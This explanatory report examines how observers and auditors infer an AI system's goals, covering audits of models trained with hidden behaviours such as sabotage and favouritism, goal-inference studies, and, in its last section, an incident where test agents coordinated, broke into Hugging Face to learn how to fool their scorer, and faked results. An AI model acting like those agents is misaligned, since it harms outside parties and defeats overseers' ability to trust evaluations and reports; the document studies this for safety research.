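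The investigator's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged over the investigator's tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and 22.2% for the hardest group, which had learned it from example conversations and then received stronger training against confessing. So a method that works on one model may fail on another that behaves in much the same way but was trained differently.

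In one case, the investigator recovered part of the training history from the model's own output. The model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers but behaved normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely noticed this by chatting with the model. One tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, and the users it invented often said they worked at Anthropic, because the users in its training data had. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on how the model had learned it.

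An audit must also avoid attributing bad goals to harmless models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person and an AI agent worked together to audit five models. The two auditors identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and didn't flag either of the two harmless ones. But the researchers hadn't trained the three models to hide what they were doing.

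In all these audits, researchers had deliberately trained the behaviour into the model. Sheshadri and colleagues note that such narrow training changes only a small part of what goes on inside a model, which may make the behaviour easier to find than one that emerged gradually during ordinary training.

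## How people watching an AI system decide what it is trying to do

Auditors can search a model's training data and examine its internal activity, but someone who watches a delivery robot cross a street or reads a chatbot's replies usually has only its behaviour as evidence. People can learn a good deal about each other from behaviour, and they start doing so in infancy.

### Reading goals from movement

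Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues first reported the jumping-circle experiment in 1995, in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*. One group of twelve-month-olds first saw the circle jump over a rectangle in its way, and they were surprised when it later jumped needlessly. A second group first saw the same jumps with the rectangle out of the way, so they had never seen a jump that made sense, and a further needless one didn't hold their attention. Liu and Spelke (2016) later found that even six-month-olds expect an agent to take the path that requires less effort.

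The 1995 paper attributed to infants the "intentional stance", Dennett's name for predicting what something will do by treating it as having beliefs and desires. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) made the more modest claim that infants explain actions by goals before they explain them by what someone wants. *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (Csibra, 2003) also describes infants' reasoning about goals as teleological, whereas some other theorists stress cues in how a thing moves.

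Whichever account is right, the infants inferred the circle's goal from how well its path suited that goal, without being told where the circle came from. They were much too young to understand a training history.

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, put this kind of reasoning into a formula. They assume that an observer expects agents to plan approximately rationally, given what the agents believe, and then works backwards from the actions:

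P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The left side is the probability of a goal once the observer has seen the actions, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right is the probability that an agent with this goal would act in this way. It is high when the actions are an efficient route to the goal, so it reflects how well the actions fit the goal. A detour lowers it if the direct path was clear, but not if a wall blocked that path. The second factor, the prior, is how probable the goal was before the agent did anything. In this model, what the observer knows about how the agent came to be can enter only through the prior.

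Baker and colleagues showed people an animated figure moving through a simple space and asked which of several marked places it was heading for. People's ratings closely matched their model's predictions. An earlier version of the model, in Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum's *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005), also predicted how an agent would act in a new situation.

The CoinRun agent, which ran past the coin once researchers moved it, shows how the two factors work together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one observer knows nothing about the training and thinks it 90% likely that the agent is trying to reach the coin and 10% likely that it is only trying to run right. Another observer knows that the coin never moved during training and thinks the two goals are equally likely. Watching more of the training levels shouldn't change either view, because both goals lead to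 the same moves there.

Then the coin moves, and the agent runs past it. Suppose an agent seeking the coin would do this 2% of the time and one trying to run right would do it 90% of the time. The first observer should then think it 83% likely that the agent is trying to run right, and the second 98%. The test narrows the gap between them from 40 percentage points to 15. So knowing about the training matters most to people who have not yet seen the system in a situation that separates the goals.

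History might also matter in a way the formula doesn't capture. Someone who learns that a program only replays a fixed routine may stop believing that it has a goal, and then there are no goals to apply the formula to. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a computer model that infers an agent's goal from its earlier behaviour and part of its current path. The model works only for agents that take roughly the shortest route. The paper acknowledges that the model has no well-defined answer to find if an agent's behaviour doesn't come from beliefs, desires and intentions. The researchers could check the model's answers because their simulator recorded the true goals, and they don't claim that behaviour alone would reveal those goals.

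### Cars, chatbots and companions

The formula can include what observers know about a system's origins, but it doesn't show that they use that knowledge. A few experiments have compared how people interpret a machine when some have been told more about it than others.

In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2024) had 54 people watch short animations of traffic from above and explain what a blue car did. In one scene, the car brakes sharply when a ball rolls out from behind a truck. The researchers called it a "self-driving car" for half the participants and a "car" for the others. Another 382 people then rated the explanations, including how much each was about the car's goals, desires or intentions.

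Calling the car self-driving made no significant difference to those ratings. A Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, favoured "no difference" by about 50 to 1. So people seem to explain a self-driving car's behaviour by its goals as readily as a human driver's. Raters also thought better of explanations that mentioned goals, and mentioning goals predicted their opinion better than anything else the researchers measured. But explanations written by people asked what had influenced the car did about as well as those written by people asked about its goal, so the study doesn't show that people prefer purposes to mechanisms.

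When asked only to describe what the car did, people still used phrases such as "in order to" or "to let" in 38% of their answers. Gyevnar and colleagues take this as a sign that people naturally describe behaviour in terms of goals. The figure is probably too high, because the most common phrase was "wait to", and someone who writes that the car waited for pedestrians to cross may only be reporting what happened.

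The study has two larger limits as evidence about whether people rely on fit or training history. The researchers told all 54 explainers where the car was going, so nobody had to work out its goal. People could also learn from the label "self-driving" what kind of thing was in control, but not how its developers had trained it.

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, come closer to telling people how a system works. In November 2024 they assigned 470 American adults without special knowledge of AI to watch one of three videos about language models, or none. One video explained how the models produce text, another described their uses as tools, and the third presented them as companions with intentions of their own. All three included the same short introduction to how the models learn from data.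 All participants then rated, from 1 to 7, to what extent language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired.

People who had watched a video gave an average rating of 2.51, not significantly different from the 2.44 given by people who hadn't. Only the companion video raised the ratings. People who saw it averaged 2.76, compared with 2.40 for the other three groups combined, so the groups that saw the machine and tool videos must have averaged about 2.4, the same as people who saw no video. Watching any video made people more confident in their ratings, with an average of 4.95 compared with 4.47.

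This is some evidence that a few minutes of video on how language models learn, even when it explains the mechanism, doesn't make people ascribe less of a mind to them. But ratings near the bottom of the scale had little room to fall, and the average combines ratings of intentions and tiredness. Every video included the introduction, so the study can't isolate its effect. Participants also rated what language models are capable of in general, not what one was trying to do on a particular occasion.

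A follow-up with 604 people in August 2025 again found that the companion video raised the ratings, now for ten capacities that included having intentions. People who had seen the machine video were less likely to go along with a language model's answer when it contradicted itself. Learning how a system works can evidently make people more careful with it without changing their view of its mind.

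*Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) mentions other experiments in which researchers introduced a chatbot by comparing it to a book, a dog, a toddler or a trained professional, then measured how warm and competent it seemed. These comparisons change what people take the system to be, but give them no information about what produced its behaviour.

Some users know a lot about how their AI system came to behave as it does because they set it up themselves. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) is a qualitative study of people who configured their own AI companions. One participant said that the core of such a partner was "an independent personality, even though that personality may be simulated". Another had set up the mechanism that woke her companion and let it use tools. She hadn't told it to return to a particular memory from their conversations, and she credited that choice to the companion.

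These users rely on the history to identify what they caused, and treat the rest as the companion's own doing. That is partly reasonable, but the rest also has causes, including the training that the company gave the model before any user configured it. People who choose to build a companion may also be unusually ready to see a personality in one, and the study has no comparison group.

Experiments on what chatbot users believe can be slow and expensive, so some researchers simulate the users instead. In *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) had language models play people talking to an assistant. Simulated users with traits such as attachment anxiety attributed more of a mind to the assistant, while the assistant's social style hardly mattered. The results also depended on which model played the user, so they are weak evidence about people. Yan and colleagues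 say that how such attributions arise in conversation is still unknown.

We know a little more about how people judge other people. In the first study of *Means to an end* (2025), 157 psychology students read stories in which a person's intention did not match the outcome. In one, a woman puts a white powder that she believes is sugar into a friend's coffee, but it is poison and the friend dies. In another, she believes the powder is poison, but it is sugar. Only about a third of the students ever judged an action by its outcome, whether they were asked if it was permissible or if the person should be punished. Putting poison in coffee fits the goal of killing very well, but most of the students judged the woman by what they had read about her beliefs.

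The researchers excluded people who misunderstood the outcomes, which probably made the students look more careful than people usually are. More importantly, these stories included an explicit intention, which a training history doesn't. A system's reward only makes some goals more likely, so we can't assume observers would give it as much weight as a stated intention.

### The robot in the library

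None of these experiments tests fit against training history, and no other known study does. The claim that people judge an AI system's goal mainly by fit is therefore an inference from how they judge moving shapes, body parts and each other. An experiment that varies both fit and training history, like the one proposed for the yugrens' paws, could test it directly.

Participants might read about a library robot with a trolley. Two groups would read that engineers trained it in a practice room where heavy books lay on every table and nothing else was heavy. One of these groups would read that the robot earned points for each table it emptied, and the other that it earned points for the weight on its trolley. A robot pursuing either goal would have earned points in the practice room. A third group would read nothing about the training.

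Everyone would then read about one evening in the library:

- **Version A:** A thin leaflet lies on a table, and a heavy box of paper stands on the floor beside it. The robot takes the leaflet, leaves the box and moves on.
- **Version B:** The leaflet and the box are in the same places. The robot takes the box, leaves the leaflet and moves on.

The question would be how likely it is that the robot is trying to clear the tables rather than load its trolley. The table shows the answers we would expect if people used only the behaviour, only the training, or both, combined using Baker and colleagues' formula. We assume that people who know the training start out thinking it 80% likely that the robot learned the goal that earned points, that people who don't know it start at 50%, and that a robot does what suits its goal 90% of the time.

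| The robot takes | Points in training were for | Behaviour only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The leaflet | Emptying tables | 90% | 80% | 97% |
| The leaflet | Weight on the trolley | 90% | 20% | 69% |
| The leaflet | Not mentioned | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| The box | Emptying tables | 10% | 80% | 31% |
| The box | Weight on the trolley | 10% | 20% | 3% |
| The box | Not mentioned | 10% | 50% | 10% |

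The second and fourth rows matter most, because in them behaviour and training point to different goals. A participant who goes mainly by behaviour in those rows isn't making a mistake. A robot that earned points for weight but leaves the heavy box has probably learned to clear tables, much as the CoinRun agent learned to run right although only the coin earned points. A robot's training only suggests what its goal might be, whereas the yugrens' history settles why they have large paws, which can't be for balancing if they are the result of a flood.

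The experiment should therefore ask a second question, such as why the robot empties tables. Someone could reasonably say that the robot is trying to clear the tables and that it does this because loading books used to earn it points. If people keep the two questions apart, as they did for the metal tubes that became windchimes, training should affect their answers about why the robot empties tables more than their answers about what it is trying to do.

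The same design would work for a language model that comments on students' essays. In training, the model could be rewarded either for improvement in the students' next essays or for how pleased the students said they were. It would then be given a weak essay by a discouraged student, and would either explain the main flaw or praise the essay. A model that praised the essay after being rewarded for improvement would correspond to the robot that takes the box after earning points for emptying tables.

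A separate group of participants, who know nothing about the training, should rate how well each action suits each goal, so that nobody bases a rating on their own verdict about the system's goal. The main participants should also have to say what earned the system points, so that the researchers can tell people who read about the training and gave it no weight from people who skipped the sentence describing it.

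### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, investigators had to make this kind of judgment about real systems. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but about 1,200 exchanged messages on a shared board, and about 700 joined the attack. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour.

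The agents might have been trying to steal the test's answers, or to learn how its automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) judged in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the second was their main motive.

Much of the investigators' evidence was the reasoning that the agents wrote as they worked, which was readable in about 1,300 transcripts. The investigators had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 attackers that joined during the busiest hour and label every reason each one gave.

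| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most of the agents mentioned both main motives, so these counts hardly separate the two. The AI analysts also labelled each agent with a primary motive, which was understanding the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or records for roughly 30%. Wijk and colleagues warn that these two motives are often hard to tell apart, because a record of another agent's attempt could contain a solution and also show how the test scored it. They had no time to check the labels in detail.

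The agents' earlier findings and beliefs are better evidence. They had worked out how to produce the answer that the test asked for, and many had concluded that their task was impossible to solve in the intended way. But their reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the answer by other means. Information about the scorer would be much more useful to an agent with that belief than another copy of the answer.

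The agents' belief was false, because OpenAI wasn't using a scorer that read transcripts. They could have passed by handing in the answers they had. An observer who knew this and saw only their actions might have found the effort senseless or suspected a more sinister purpose. Baker and colleagues' model also requires us to judge how well actions suit a goal by what the agent believes. In this case, investigators could read the agents' beliefs.

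What made an agent stop is also evidence of what it was trying to do. One agent that had coordinated much of the earlier work on fooling the scorer asked others to look for a connection between Hugging Face's systems and the programs in the test. They found none, and it then seemed to lose interest in the attack. The general drop in activity around then is weaker evidence, because many agents stopped running at the same moment, probably for an outside reason.

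The written reasoning is imperfect evidence. The AI analysts were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which also made up about 5% of the agents involved, and Wijk and colleagues found that the analysts often adopted the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. That could make the agents' reasons look more coherent or innocent than they were. Many agents also wanted to falsify the record of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contain faked results. The agents didn't seem interested in falsifying their reasoning, but Wijk and colleagues say they can't rule out having missed subtler deception.

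The training history played almost no part in the verdict, because the investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. One researcher mentioned that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they took requests on the board as instructions. OpenAI removed some details of how it had trained the main model from the published report. METR thinks a fuller investigation should cover how the behaviour arose and, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, wants investigators to ask whether particular reinforcement learning runs strengthened the misbehaviour.

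The answer could affect how we describe the motive. One of the investigators wrote about the incident on the blog Planned Obsolescence. A reader of the reposted essay suggested more simply that the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do that. This doesn't contradict the report, since agents could want to understand the scorer in order to pass. Both descriptions fit what happened, as with the frog that might be after flies or food.

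The two explanations lead to different predictions. If the agents were only trying to complete their tasks, they should stop attacking scorers when they get tasks they can solve honestly. If training had rewarded getting past scorers, they might look for ways past them even then. The investigators couldn't test this on the main model because OpenAI didn't give them the means to run it and said that its own researchers couldn't run it either.
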